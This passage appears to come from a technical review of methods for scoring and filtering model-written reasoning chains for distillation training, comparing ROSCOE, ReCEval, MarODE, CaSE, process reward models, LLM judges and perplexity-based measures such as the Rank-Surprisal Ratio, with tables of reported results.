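The ROSCOE paper uses Somers' D to measure how well a score detects a given error. For a random pair of chains, one with the error and one without it, D is the probability that the chain without the error scores higher, minus the probability that it scores lower. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means chance. Ignoring ties, the chain without the error scores higher 96% of the time when D is 0.92, and about 70% of the time when D is 0.39. The table gives the results for ROSCOE's four groups of scores on two datasets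 of each kind.

| Group of scores | EntailmentBank (damaged) | MATH (damaged) | DROP (human-judged) | GSM8K (human-judged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, including faithfulness and informativeness | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Similarity of whole steps or chains | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Contradiction | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Perplexity and grammar | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.21 | −0.18 |

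MATH contains competition problems, and GSM8K contains grade-school word problems. The negative value means that GSM8K chains with errors tended to get higher fluency scores than chains without them, so reversing the scores would have worked better for finding mathematical errors.

Each figure is the highest significant value for any score in the group on any type of error, so the table shows each group's best result. For example, the alignment group's 0.92 and 0.94 on damaged chains come from a repetition score detecting steps that the researchers had copied verbatim. A plain text comparison could also detect these copies. On MATH, Faithfulness-Step reached 0.61 for negated steps, 0.38 for a randomly changed number and 0.04 for a deleted step. On the human-judged GSM8K chains, it had no significant correlation with any type of error.

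The 0.82 on DROP also comes from a repetition score, here used to detect redundant information. The same score had almost no relation to the experts' ratings of overall quality (0.04) or to missing steps (−0.02). Prasad and colleagues note that fewer than a fifth of the DROP chains have more than one step. A one-step chain cannot repeat an earlier step, so the score may partly be separating short chains from longer ones.

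Missing steps are a more serious gap. The experts found them in 396 of the 965 chains, more often than any other error, and Golovneva and colleagues report that ROSCOE does not detect them consistently without a human-written solution. Deleting a step can improve a score. In EQASC, a set of common-sense questions with very short explanations, Self-Consistency had a D of −0.71 for deleted steps, probably because fewer steps leave fewer pairs that could conflict. Training on chains with most of their steps missing can make a student worse, so a filter that lets such chains through could do harm.

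The results on damaged chains may also have been inflated because Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned the embedding model on the training portions of the same datasets, damaged by the same rules. For negated steps on MATH, Faithfulness-Step had a D of 0.14 with the standard model and 0.61 with the fine-tuned one. This advantage disappeared on the human-judged chains, where a different, off-the-shelf embedding model gave the alignment group a higher best value than the fine-tuned model did on all five datasets, including 0.50 compared with 0.39 on GSM8K.

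ReCEval improved on some of these results. Prasad and colleagues damaged EntailmentBank chains more subtly, by altering their intermediate conclusions. ReCEval's D for hallucinated content was 0.89, compared with 0.62 for the best ROSCOE group, and for irrelevant added sentences it was 0.67 against 0.54. ROSCOE remained better at detecting verbatim repetition (0.83 against 0.66). On GSM8K, ReCEval's best correlation with overall quality was 0.36, up from 0.28 for ROSCOE. At 0.36, ReCEval ranks two chains of different quality correctly about 68% of the time, which is a weak basis for discarding any particular chain. It was also worse than ROSCOE at detecting arithmetic errors. Prasad and colleagues suggest checking arithmetic with a calculator, which is closer to a task-specific criterion.

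How a chain is split into steps also affects how well a score detects errors. When Prasad and colleagues treated each sentence as a step, the validity score detected swapped content with a D of 0.38. D was 0.28 with each claim as a step and only 0.13 with the whole chain as one step. Li and colleagues applied ROSCOE to chatbot answers and found the scores noisy, dependent on a step-by-step format and highly sensitive to style, and used LLM judges instead.

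### Why a cut-off does not carry over

Somers' D measures how well a score ranks chains within a dataset, but filtering also requires a cut-off. Golovneva and colleagues looked for cut-offs that would work across datasets and concluded that finding them was not currently possible, either with their own scores or with older ones.

Informativeness-Chain compares a single embedding of the whole chain with one of the whole problem. On EntailmentBank, a cut-off score of about 0.95, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.90, separates intact chains from those with a repeated step. The same cut-off would reject almost every chain in EQASC, including the sound ones.

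The form of the problems probably explains this. An EntailmentBank problem lists the facts needed for the deduction, and a sound chain repeats them. An EQASC problem can be just a short question, such as where water is likely to form beads. A sound chain answers it with outside facts about condensation and cold surfaces, so it resembles the problem much less. A score can rank chains almost perfectly within each dataset even if the good chains in one dataset get lower scores than the bad chains in the other.

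In a mixed training set, a single cut-off would therefore favour tasks whose solutions repeat the problem. A separate cut-off for each dataset avoids this, but someone must label good and bad chains from each one, which makes a general criterion less appealing. Keeping the top half of each dataset needs no labels, but it removes half the chains however many are good. Comparing only chains written for the same question removes differences between problems, but with the cosines above, C would still score higher than D.

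### A broader test of the scores

In *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026) argue that ROSCOE's near-perfect results depend on the kinds of damage used to test it. They had five models write chains assessing 8,600 political claims. They then applied zero to six of 14 kinds of damage to each chain and checked whether the scores fell as the damage increased.

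The older scores barely responded. Depending on which model had written the chains, D was between 0.06 and 0.10 for an average of ROSCOE's scores and between 0.00 and 0.05 for ReCEval. An LLM judge did no better than ReCEval's best result. The team's own score, MarODE, reached 0.24 to 0.29. It is a weighted sum of three parts:

- Coherence comes from simulated random walks between steps, in which a jump to a step with a similar meaning is more likely. The score is the share of jumps that land on a neighbouring step.
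- Quality combines a penalty for redundancy with a running estimate of whether the argument keeps moving in one direction. A differential equation updates the estimate smoothly from step to step.
- Evidence rises when an inference model finds that the supplied evidence entails a step and falls when it finds a contradiction.

This test has its own bias, because the same researchers designed both the damage and the score that detected it best. They also assumed that each additional alteration lowers quality by the same amount, whether it adds surface noise or breaks the argument, so a score that rightly ignored the noise would be rated worse.

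Their comparison with human judgments avoids that problem. Three experts rated 600 chains from four reasoning datasets. D ranged from −0.03 to 0.21 for the ROSCOE average, from −0.02 to 0.26 for ReCEval and from 0.17 to 0.34 for MarODE. The researchers had picked these chains as high-quality reference data, so their quality may have varied little, which would make all three scores look worse. Even so, MarODE's D of 0.19 on GSM8K means it ranks two chains of different quality correctly only about 59% of the time.

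The part of MarODE that best matched expert judgment changed with the task. On EntailmentBank, the evidence part alone had a D of 0.17 and the coherence part 0.03. On GSM8K, the coherence part alone had a D of 0.18. On StrategyQA, the quality part was best at 0.22, and the evidence part had 0.07. This matters for the choice between general and task-specific criteria, because a developer who fixed the weights in advance would need to know what kind of task the filter would be used on.

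MarODE also excludes the conclusion by design. Chain C, which moves steadily in one direction and stays close to the agreement, might well score higher than chain D.

### Choosing and rewarding chains by score

A score that detects errors imperfectly might still be useful if higher-scoring chains led to better answers. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Small Language Models Help Large Language Models Reason Better?* with a method called LM-guided chain-of-thought. An 80-million-parameter model generated the reasoning, and an 11-billion-parameter model used it to answer questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require facts from several passages.

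The researchers first trained the small model on the large model's chains, keeping only those that reached the right answer and gave the reasoning before it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the small model for chains that scored well on eight qualities: factuality, relevance, logicality, consistency, coherence, fluency, naturalness and readability. In another variant, the small model wrote several chains and the large model received the highest-scoring one. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

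| Source of the reasoning | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Large model's own chain | 48.3% | 40.0% |
| Small model, trained on filtered chains | 50.7% | 50.6% |
| Same, rewarded for quality scores | 50.3% | 50.7% |
| Same, rewarded for quality scores and right answers | 50.8% | 50.3% |
| Rewarded for quality scores, best-scoring chain chosen | 50.0% | 50.1% |

Almost all of the improvement came before training used any quality score. After that, the results changed by less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance with 2,000 questions per dataset. Choosing the best-scoring chain produced the highest quality scores but slightly worse answers.

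The way Lee and colleagues computed the scores may be partly to blame, because their reward was crude enough that a chain could easily score well without reasoning well. They measured factuality and relevance by word overlap with the passages and the question, which again rewards restatement. For the other six qualities, they trained two simple classifiers on word frequencies, using 90 hand-labelled chains, and tested them on ten more.

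The hand labels looked more promising. Among 100 chains, people rated those that led to right answers significantly higher for coherence, readability and logicality, but about the same for fluency and naturalness. "Coherence" here meant freedom from redundant information, so D would score well on it. The association between ratings and right answers does not show that better-written chains cause better answers, because easy questions may produce both clear reasoning and right answers. If so, picking the clearest chain for a hard question would not make its answer more likely to be right.

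Prasad and colleagues had more success. They sampled 20 chains per GSM8K question from FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, and used the answer from the chain that ranked best across their ReCEval scores. This gave 20.5% accuracy, compared with 17.3% when the model wrote a single chain by always choosing the most probable next token. Selecting chains with different groups of ROSCOE scores gave between 17.8% and 19.0%. Because they ranked only chains for the same question, it did not matter that cut-offs drift between datasets. But they did not compare the result with a simple majority vote over the 20 answers, which requires no scoring of the reasoning.

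These experiments measured whether a score leads to right answers, but a developer with an answer key can already select chains with right answers. To be worth adding, a text score would have to separate A and D from B, and the chains it selects would have to train a better student than those selected by the answer check alone. Golovneva and colleagues left using their scores to improve task performance for future work, and neither Lee and colleagues nor Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned a student on right-answer chains selected by such scores.

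## Language models as judges of reasoning steps

None of the text scores involves calculating when Dana's deposit is due, so none of them detects the error in chain C. A capable language model can do this calculation, so developers have one grade the chains, or train a smaller model to grade them, and keep the chains that score well. The results depend heavily on choices that are easy to overlook, such as how much of the chain the model is given when it grades a step.

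### Rubrics and reward models

An LLM judge needs only a prompt. For the data described in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, gpt-oss-120b rated each response from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. *LegalOne* (2026), a report on models for legal work, describes a judge that scores from 1 to 10. Its criteria include whether the reasoning covers the key inferences and keeps to one position, and whether the answer agrees with the reasoning. Nearly all of these criteria would suit any subject. The rubric also mentions "legal soundness", but the judge has to work out what that requires in each case.

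In the LLM-jp-4 project, gpt-oss-120b graded its own reasoning. In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues warn that a model evaluating its own reasoning may confidently call a step coherent when it does not follow from the previous one. They alter chains in controlled ways to separate real dependence between steps from the judge's bias. Using a different model as judge is a simpler precaution, though two models can still make the same mistake.

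A process reward model scores each step of a chain, usually for correctness. Developers train it to reproduce reference scores that people or an automatic procedure have given to the steps of example chains. It may do poorly on reasoning unlike its training data. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) tested such models on 2,995 flawed chains covering six patterns of reasoning, including deduction, decomposition and verification, and found notable weaknesses. Pathak and colleagues point out that good process reward models exist mainly for mathematics. Developers in other fields may therefore have to train their own.

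Some training experiments favour judge filters but do not show how much judging the steps contributed. Lei, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration*, trained two 7-billion-parameter students on chains from Gemini 1.5 Pro. They first discarded chains with wrong answers, then had a judge discard any remaining chains with invented or spurious steps. Without these two checks, mean accuracy over three benchmarks fell from 69.8% to 65.7% for the Mistral student and from 69.6% to 56.1% for the Gemma student. Because they removed both checks together, the answer check alone might account for the whole difference.

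*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared training data selected by DeepSeek-V3 with random selections of the same size. DeepSeek-V3's selections generally produced a better Llama-2-7B-Chat student, but random selections sometimes matched them at intermediate sizes. A simple classifier using a small model's internal representations selected data about as well as DeepSeek-V3, so a filter may not need a powerful judge.

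### How much of the chain the judge sees

A judge that reads a whole chain sees its final answer. Because Chain B ends with the right answer, a judge might be lenient about the miscounted date in the middle. Pathak and colleagues also give the judge the correct answer. This helps it spot errors, but may also lead it to reward any chain that ends correctly. The filter would then only be checking final answers, with more compute than a direct comparison needs.

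The alternative is to show the judge only the question and the steps up to the one it is grading. This removes hindsight, but also information the judge may need. A step that sets up a useful calculation can look pointless before the calculation appears, and a dead end can look promising.

Long chains are also harder to judge because a step may depend on something many paragraphs earlier. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* proposes identifying the few earlier steps that each step relies on, so that the judge can check it against those. The last sentence of chain A, "the landlord still has time", relies only on the premise that the deposit is due on 24 March.

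Judging step by step also takes more compute. Pathak and colleagues paid about $12 to have GPT-4o-mini grade 13,500 chains, with one call per chain. At that price, grading 159,000 chains would cost about $140. Judging each step of a 50-step chain separately on two criteria takes 100 calls.

### From step scores to a chain score

A developer has to combine the step scores to decide whether to keep or discard a whole chain. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) prints the scores that its process reward model gave to two attempts at one problem. The task is to find the greatest value of $-a^2 + 1/b^2$ when $a$ is between −6 and −2 and $b$ is between 3 and 5. One attempt minimizes $-a^2$ instead of maximizing it, and so reaches −323/9 instead of the correct −35/9.

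The steps in the wrong attempt's thinking part scored 0.98, 1.00, 0.50, 0.90, 0.30, 0.24 and 0.28. The mistake is in the fifth step, where the scores drop. Their mean is 0.60 and their minimum is 0.24, compared with 0.95 and 0.82 for the correct attempt's thinking part. A cut-off of 0.5 on the mean would keep both attempts, but the same cut-off on the minimum, which is equivalent to requiring every step to pass, would keep only the correct one.

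The mean becomes less sensitive as chains get longer. If 49 steps score 0.95 and one disastrous step scores 0.05, the mean is still 0.93. The minimum has the opposite weakness, because every additional step is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly rejects a sound step with probability $e$, and its errors are independent, a sound chain of $N$ steps survives with probability

$$P(\text{kept}) = (1-e)^N$$

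If a judge wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, a filter that rejects every chain with a flagged step keeps 82% of sound 10-step chains but only 36% of sound 50-step chains. It therefore favours short chains, which tend to come from easier problems.

Applying a cut-off to every step may also discard good chains over harmless slips. In the solution after its thinking part, the correct attempt above has a step that wrongly states that $b^2$ is smallest when $b$ is largest in absolute value, yet picks the right value, $b = 3$. The reward model gave this step 0.67. The low score is deserved, but a cut-off of 0.7 would remove a chain whose answer and overall method are right.

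### CaSE: judging relevance and coherence

Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, provide the best evidence that general criteria can select useful training data. In their method, causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE), a judge assesses each step on two criteria:

- Relevance: the step is grounded in the question and addresses a necessary part of the solution.
- Coherence: the step follows logically from the preceding steps.

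The judge receives the question and the earlier steps, but nothing later. "Causal" refers to this restriction, not to causal faithfulness.

To test the judges, Do and colleagues took 100 model-written solutions to GSM8K problems and 100 to MATH problems. Half of the solutions in each set contained an error. Three mathematics education experts per set labelled whether each step was relevant and whether it was coherent, and the correctness labels came from earlier datasets. Seven language models then judged the steps, both with the whole solution in view and with CaSE. The table gives the share of steps on which the models agreed with the human labels, averaged over the seven models.

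| Solutions | Judge sees | Relevance | Coherence | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Whole solution | 87.3% | 88.0% | 70.9% |
| GSM8K | Earlier steps only | 88.0% | 88.4% | 90.7% |
| MATH | Whole solution | 83.0% | 81.7% | 73.5% |
| MATH | Earlier steps only | 84.9% | 84.1% | 90.7% |

Hiding the later steps improved agreement on correctness by 17 to 20 points, but it improved agreement on relevance and coherence, the criteria the filter uses, by less than 2.5 points. Some of the improvement may come from asking about one step at a time.

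Agreement looks high partly because most steps are good. GPT-4o with CaSE matched the relevance labels on 91.5% of GSM8K steps, but its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on relevant and irrelevant steps, was only 0.74. If both figures come from the same pool of steps, its F1 on irrelevant steps was about 0.5. A judge could get that score by finding half of the irrelevant steps and wrongly flagging one relevant step for each irrelevant step it finds.

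Do and colleagues then used CaSE to filter training data in two ways. First, they removed low-scoring steps from s1K-1.1, a public set of 1,000 problems with chains from DeepSeek-R1. Second, they used the large pool of Gemini chains from which other researchers had chosen the original s1K set for difficulty, diversity and quality. They selected 1,000 chains in which every step passed both criteria. Do and colleagues put the size of the pool at 159,000 chains, while Zou and colleagues put it at 59,000.

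They report that both filters improved results on MATH, on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA and on AIME 2024, with especially large gains from choosing whole chains. Randomly deleting steps had made another student model worse, so the first filter's success suggests that it matters which steps are removed.

For the second filter, they also give exact accuracies by student size:

| Student size (parameters) | Trained on s1K | Trained on 1,000 CaSE-selected chains | Extra right answers out of 90 |
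|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 16.7% | 18.9% | 2 |
| 8 billion | 18.9% | 24.4% | 5 |
| 32 billion | 30.0% | 36.7% | 6 |

The paper's table does not name the benchmark, but it is almost certainly AIME 2024, because every figure is a multiple of one ninetieth, which fits three runs over that test's 30 problems. The changes are all improvements, but they amount to a handful of answers on a small test. The same table shows that the 32-billion-parameter student's chains became more coherent and relevant, but CaSE both filtered the training data and scored these chains, so any bias it has affects both steps. In a separate experiment without training, adding the two criteria to the models' instructions raised accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 by an average of 1.1 points.

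The comparison also doesn't show why the filter works, because Do and colleagues tested it against random selection and s1K but not against a filter in which the same judge checks correctness. They did find that, among the roughly 50 flawed GSM8K solutions, those in which every step was relevant and coherent reached the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. But this also means chains with errors can pass both criteria.

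Chain B might be one of them. Its steps stay on the subject, and a judge may treat the miscounted date as a calculation error rather than a failure of coherence. Chain B also ignores the keys, but a judge that scores each step has no step to mark down for an omission. Chain C should fail on coherence if the judge works out the dates. Chain D should pass because the judge can read the agreement in the question.

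CaSE's relevance criterion, which is worded the same way for every task, is whether a step addresses a "necessary part" of the solution. Applying it to the deposit case requires knowing that the return of the keys is necessary. CaSE therefore still depends on knowledge of the task, but this comes from the judge instead of the person who writes the rubric. Do and colleagues tested CaSE on mathematics and science, where current models have extensive knowledge of what a solution needs. Their results provide little evidence about how well it would work for a specialised contract or a company's internal rules.

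### Different names for the same quality

A rubric with four criteria may measure fewer than four qualities. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier sort criteria into factuality, validity, coherence and utility. Pathak and colleagues based their four-part rubric on this survey. They had nine models answer questions from six benchmarks and compared the average scores for the 54 model-benchmark pairs.

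Faithfulness, coherence and utility were strongly correlated with one another, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. Factuality was less correlated with these three (0.35 to 0.61). Ranking the models by faithfulness, coherence or utility alone gave nearly the same order as using all four criteria (a correlation of at least 0.99).

The wording of the rubric explains some of this overlap. A logical leap lowers the faithfulness score, and "missing connecting logic" lowers the coherence score. Repetition lowers utility, but it usually also disrupts the flow. The judge also gives all four scores in a single response, so its overall assessment may influence each score. However, a filter works on individual chains, and the correlations might be weaker across individual chains than across averages.

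Factuality scores can diverge from scores on other criteria. In one of the study's examples, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning correctly divides 249 pages by three days to get 83 pages a day, then repeats a sentence about producing the final answer for about 8,600 characters. The judge gave it 5 for factuality, since nothing in it contradicts the problem, but 2 for faithfulness, 1 for utility and 1 for coherence. A chain can also reason consistently from an invented fact, which should mainly lower its factuality score.

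Pathak and colleagues average the four scores, so the underlying quality that three of them share gets about three quarters of the weight. A developer who requires a high score on all four doesn't get four independent checks either. It would take less work to keep factuality and one of the three overlapping criteria, and the developer could use the effort saved to check something that neither covers.

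The judge's scores are also fairly coarse. On a five-point scale, they fell within one point of a human rating 78% of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Only one person rated each chain, so the study cannot show how often two people would have agreed. GPT-4o gave exactly the same score as GPT-4o-mini 50% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 41% of the time. A rule that keeps only chains with perfect scores may therefore select different chains if the developer changes the judge.

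Process reward models can miss repetition because each repeated line may be valid on its own. Pathak and colleagues tried Math-Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, on the mathematics benchmarks, combining its step scores by minimum, mean or last step. Math-Shepherd ranked Phi-4-Reasoning first of the nine models, whereas their own measure ranked it eighth. But their measure covers only the 10% of chains in which a model was most confident, and repetition inflates confidence. When GPT-4o-mini graded randomly chosen chains across all six benchmarks, it also ranked Phi-4-Reasoning first. The difference in ranking therefore comes largely from which chains they scored, and a simple repetition rule would remove the worst chains anyway.

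### Process reward models and long chains

Reasoning models write a long thinking part, with false starts and corrections, and then a short, tidy response. Zou and colleagues tested whether earlier process reward models, trained mostly on tidy solutions, could select good examples of this longer format. Four such models scored every step in the pool of Gemini chains. For each model, the researchers averaged the step scores in each chain and trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the 1,000 highest-scoring chains. The table compares the resulting students, including one trained on chains chosen by the new model, ReasonFlux-PRM.

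| How the 1,000 chains were chosen | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16.7% | 20.0% | 68.4% | 34.8% |
| Math-Shepherd (7B) | 13.3% | 6.7% | 67.8% | 33.3% |
| Skywork (7B) | 13.3% | 13.3% | 71.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM (7B) | 26.7% | 20.0% | 73.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM (72B) | 33.3% | 26.7% | 77.0% | 39.4% |
| Same 72B model, scoring only the response | 36.7% | 26.7% | 77.8% | 40.9% |
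| People (s1K) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 78.8% | 41.4% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM (7B) | 40.0% | 33.3% | 84.8% | 47.5% |

Math-Shepherd did worse than random selection on all four tests, although by only one and two problems on AIME. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did much better than random and came close to s1K. But it did at least as well when it scored only the final response, so its scores for the long reasoning seem to have added nothing.

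Zou and colleagues attribute this to the difference in format. Thinking text revisits earlier steps and tries unproductive assumptions, which a model trained on tidy solutions may treat as errors. The 72-billion-parameter model scored thinking text from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini in similar ranges, but its scores separated the two teachers' final responses more clearly.

ReasonFlux-PRM is trained to predict two kinds of score. One of them, the step score, combines three measures: how closely a thinking step resembles the corresponding step of the final response, how sound GPT-4o judges the thinking step to be, and how similar it is to the previous one. Unlike CaSE, this scoring uses hindsight by design, since it compares each thinking step with the final response.

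The second kind of score covers the whole chain. GPT-4o summarises its strategy as a template, and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tries to solve the problem five times by following that template. The score is the share of correct attempts, so it measures whether the strategy helps another model. That is close to what a developer wants from training data, but obtaining these scores requires an answer key. The final score for a chain is

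$$S = \bar{s} + \alpha w$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the mean of its step scores, $w$ is its whole-chain score and $\alpha$ sets how much $w$ counts.

Raising the weight $\alpha$ from 0.1, where step scores dominate, to 0.8 increased the student's accuracy from 26.7% to 40.0% on AIME 2024, from 6.7% to 33.3% on AIME 2025, and from 81.2% to 83.6% on MATH500. The whole-chain score seems to account for much of the gain on the hardest problems, although this AIME 2025 test had only 15 questions.

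ReasonFlux-PRM's row in the table above somewhat overstates its performance, because no single value of the weight $\alpha$ produced all of its results. The 40.0% on AIME 2024 came from $\alpha = 0.8$. The 84.8% on MATH500 came from $\alpha = 1.0$, which gave only 33.3% on AIME 2024. Even so, the student trained with $\alpha = 0.8$ matched or beat the s1K student on all three tests for which Zou and colleagues varied $\alpha$.

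A more serious doubt is that the methods may have selected from different sets of chains. The main text describes the pool of Gemini chains, but an appendix describes selecting the top 1,000 from OpenThoughts-114k, whose chains come from DeepSeek-R1. If ReasonFlux-PRM selected from the R1 chains and the other methods from the Gemini chains, some of its advantage could come from a better teacher.

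### Clear chains and useful chains

CaSE suggests that relevant, coherent chains train better students. Yet in the comparison described earlier, the R1 chains usually trained the best student, and the rule-built chains trained the weakest, though people found them far clearer. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the R1 chains as summaries of under 100 words and as explanations of the answer.

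Readers greatly preferred the rewritten versions. They rated how well they could follow each step without confusion at 4.28 out of 5 for the explanations, 4.54 for the summaries, and 3.46 for the originals. They also rated the originals as the most mentally demanding. But every student model except Qwen3-8B was less accurate when trained on the summaries or explanations than when trained on the original R1 chains.

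Some of the questions are similar to CaSE's criteria. Readers rated whether the reasoning had major gaps and whether it agreed with the facts provided, and the R1 chains came last on both.

However, CaSE selects among chains that one teacher wrote in one style, whereas Bhambri and colleagues compared kinds of chain that differ in author, length and format. Short summaries may be poor training data because they leave out the search that led to the answer, rather than because they are clear. The judgments also differ, since each reader in Bhambri and colleagues' study rated five whole examples, while CaSE assesses individual steps. A reader can get lost in a long chain even if every step follows from the one before.

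The study therefore undermines the idea that the chains people find clearest are the best training data, but it does not contradict CaSE's results. A closer test would use several R1 chains for each question, all of similar length and with correct answers. One student model would train on the chains that readers found clearest, and another on chains chosen at random.

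## Perplexity and the fit between a chain and the model trained on it

The same chains can train one student model well and another badly, but a judge or a text score gives a chain the same mark whichever model will learn from it. A filter might therefore work better if it used the student, as the scores in this section do. Before training, a developer runs each chain through the student and records the probability the student assigns to each of the teacher's tokens. Most of these scores need no judge or answer key.

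### Low perplexity as a filter

The simplest rule, introduced by an earlier method called GRAPE, keeps the candidate chain with the lowest perplexity under the student, on the theory that a model learns most easily from text close to what it would write anyway. Just, Ko and Jia (2025) tested this rule in *Distilling Reasoning into Student LLMs*. For each of 8,890 mathematics problems, they drew 16 solutions with correct answers from one teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They then trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the solutions with the highest, middling and lowest perplexity for each problem. Mean accuracy over seven mathematics tests was 29.2% with the highest-perplexity solutions, 33.8% with the middling ones and 36.8% with the lowest. The student had scored 35.3% before training, so only the lowest-perplexity solutions improved it.

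The rule failed when the chains were long and came from several teachers. For 817 hard problems, Just and colleagues collected chains from Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, many of them over 10,000 tokens. The Qwen3-32B chains were the most predictable to the 7-billion-parameter student, with an average surprisal of 0.70 against 0.74 for QwQ-32B and 0.80 for DeepSeek-R1. Yet training the student on the Qwen3-32B chains gave the lowest score, 36.5%, and training it on the QwQ-32B chains gave the highest, 41.7%.

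The training loss suggests why a student model learns little from very predictable chains. When the student already gives a token a probability near 1, the loss on that token is near zero, so training on it barely changes the student. A chain full of tokens to which the student gives probabilities near zero produces large changes, but these may push the student towards habits that its existing abilities don't support.

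Both effects appear in an experiment by Yang and colleagues that used 11 teachers, five students and 5,000 mathematics problems. For the student Qwen-2.5-7B, chains from Magistral-Small had the lowest average surprisal (0.55) and led to 47.6% accuracy. Chains from QwQ-32B had a surprisal of 0.82 and led to 52.0%. Chains from GPT-OSS-20B had the highest surprisal, 1.36, and led to 42.7%.

Across all 11 teachers, low surprisal still looks moderately useful, because its rank correlation with this student's accuracy is 0.55. But nearly all of that correlation comes from three teachers, the two GPT-OSS models and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, whose chains have unusually high surprisal under the student. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published figures is close to zero. For the strongest student, Qwen-3-14B, the relationship reverses among the remaining eight teachers, and more surprising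 chains tend to produce a better student. A perplexity ceiling can therefore remove badly matched teachers, but a lower score below that ceiling is no reason to prefer a chain.

### Scoring each sentence in a short context

Just and colleagues blamed the failure on chain length. A student that has rarely seen 10,000-token texts may give unreliable probabilities deep inside one. Their alternative, local naturalness, scores each sentence given only the question and the four sentences before it, and then averages over the $n$ sentences:

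$$\text{local}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \overline{\log p}\,(h_i \mid x, h_{i-4}, \ldots, h_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $h_i$ is a sentence, and the bar means an average over the sentence's tokens. Higher scores are better. The score ranked the three teachers in the right order for both a 7-billion and a 32-billion-parameter student. But a random ordering of three teachers would be right one time in six, and both students scored the same chains, so the two results are not independent.

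The selection test is better evidence. For each problem, the researchers chose one chain from the three teachers' answers. The 32-billion-parameter student reached 65.1% with chains chosen at random, 63.2% with those of lowest perplexity and 72.6% with those of highest local naturalness. The smaller student reached 40.7%, 41.2% and 44.0% with the same three methods. Training on QwQ-32B's chains alone gave the larger student 71.9%, so most of its gain came from favouring a good teacher.

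With more teachers, the short context made little difference. Yang and colleagues found that local surprisal had an average correlation of 0.51 with student accuracy, compared with 0.49 for ordinary surprisal.

### The Rank-Surprisal Ratio

Yang and colleagues proposed a score meant to favor only chains that fall between the two extremes. It combines a token's surprisal with its rank, which is 1 plus the number of vocabulary tokens to which the student assigns a higher probability. A token can have a low probability and still rank second or third. They consider such tokens the useful ones, because they differ from what the student would most likely write but are tokens it could still plausibly write.

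For a chain of $T$ tokens with ranks $r_t$ and surprisals $s_t$, the Rank-Surprisal Ratio is

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min(r_t,\,100)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t}$$

and lower is better. The table works it out for four invented three-token phrases from the deposit case. It treats "XXIV" as a single token.

| Phrase | Probabilities | Ranks | Sum of surprisals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three words copied from the agreement | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.32 | 9.5 |
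| "due 15 March" | 0.50, 0.16, 0.80 | 1, 1, 1 | 2.75 | 1.09 |
| "due 24 March" | 0.50, 0.02, 0.80 | 1, 3, 1 | 4.83 | 1.04 |
| "due XXIV March" | 0.50, 0.00001, 0.80 | 1, 5,000, 1 | 12.43 | 8.2 |

The copied words score badly because the ratio divides by their surprise, which is almost zero, and the Roman numeral does so because its rank is very poor. Without the cap of 100, the numeral's ratio would be about 402, and one odd token could decide the score of a whole chain.

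The two dates score almost the same, and the small difference does not depend on which date is correct. If the student ranked "24" fourth instead of third, the ratio for "24" would rise to 1.24 and the wrong date would get the better score.

Real chains show the same extremes. GPT-OSS-20B writes in a clipped style. In its phrase "Check no extra trick", Qwen-2.5-7B ranked "no" 504th among possible next tokens. Nemotron-Super, a teacher from Nvidia, writes conventional sentences in which nearly every token is the student's top-ranked prediction.

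Averaging each token's ratio of rank to surprisal gave values in the tens of millions, because some tokens have a surprisal very close to zero. Dividing the sum of the ranks by the sum of the surprisals avoids this problem. It is equivalent to weighting each token's ratio by its surprisal, so those tokens contribute little.

### Which scores predict the trained student

Yang and colleagues compared the scores by having each teacher answer every problem three times and training each student separately on each resulting set, for a total of 165 training runs. For each student, they then correlated the teachers' averages on each score with the student's accuracy on four mathematics tests after training on each teacher's chains. The table gives the size of the average correlation over the five students.

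| Score | Uses the student? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | Yes | 0.11 |
| Teacher's own accuracy | No | 0.23 |
| Verified accuracy (share of right answers) | No | 0.33 |
| Average surprisal | Yes | 0.49 |
| Average surprisal, local context | Yes | 0.51 |
| Quality according to an LLM judge | No | 0.52 |
| Average chain length | No | 0.53 |
| Average rank | Yes | 0.59 |
| GRACE | Yes | 0.59 |
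| Rule-based quality | No | 0.65 |
| Rank-Surprisal Ratio | Yes | 0.86 |

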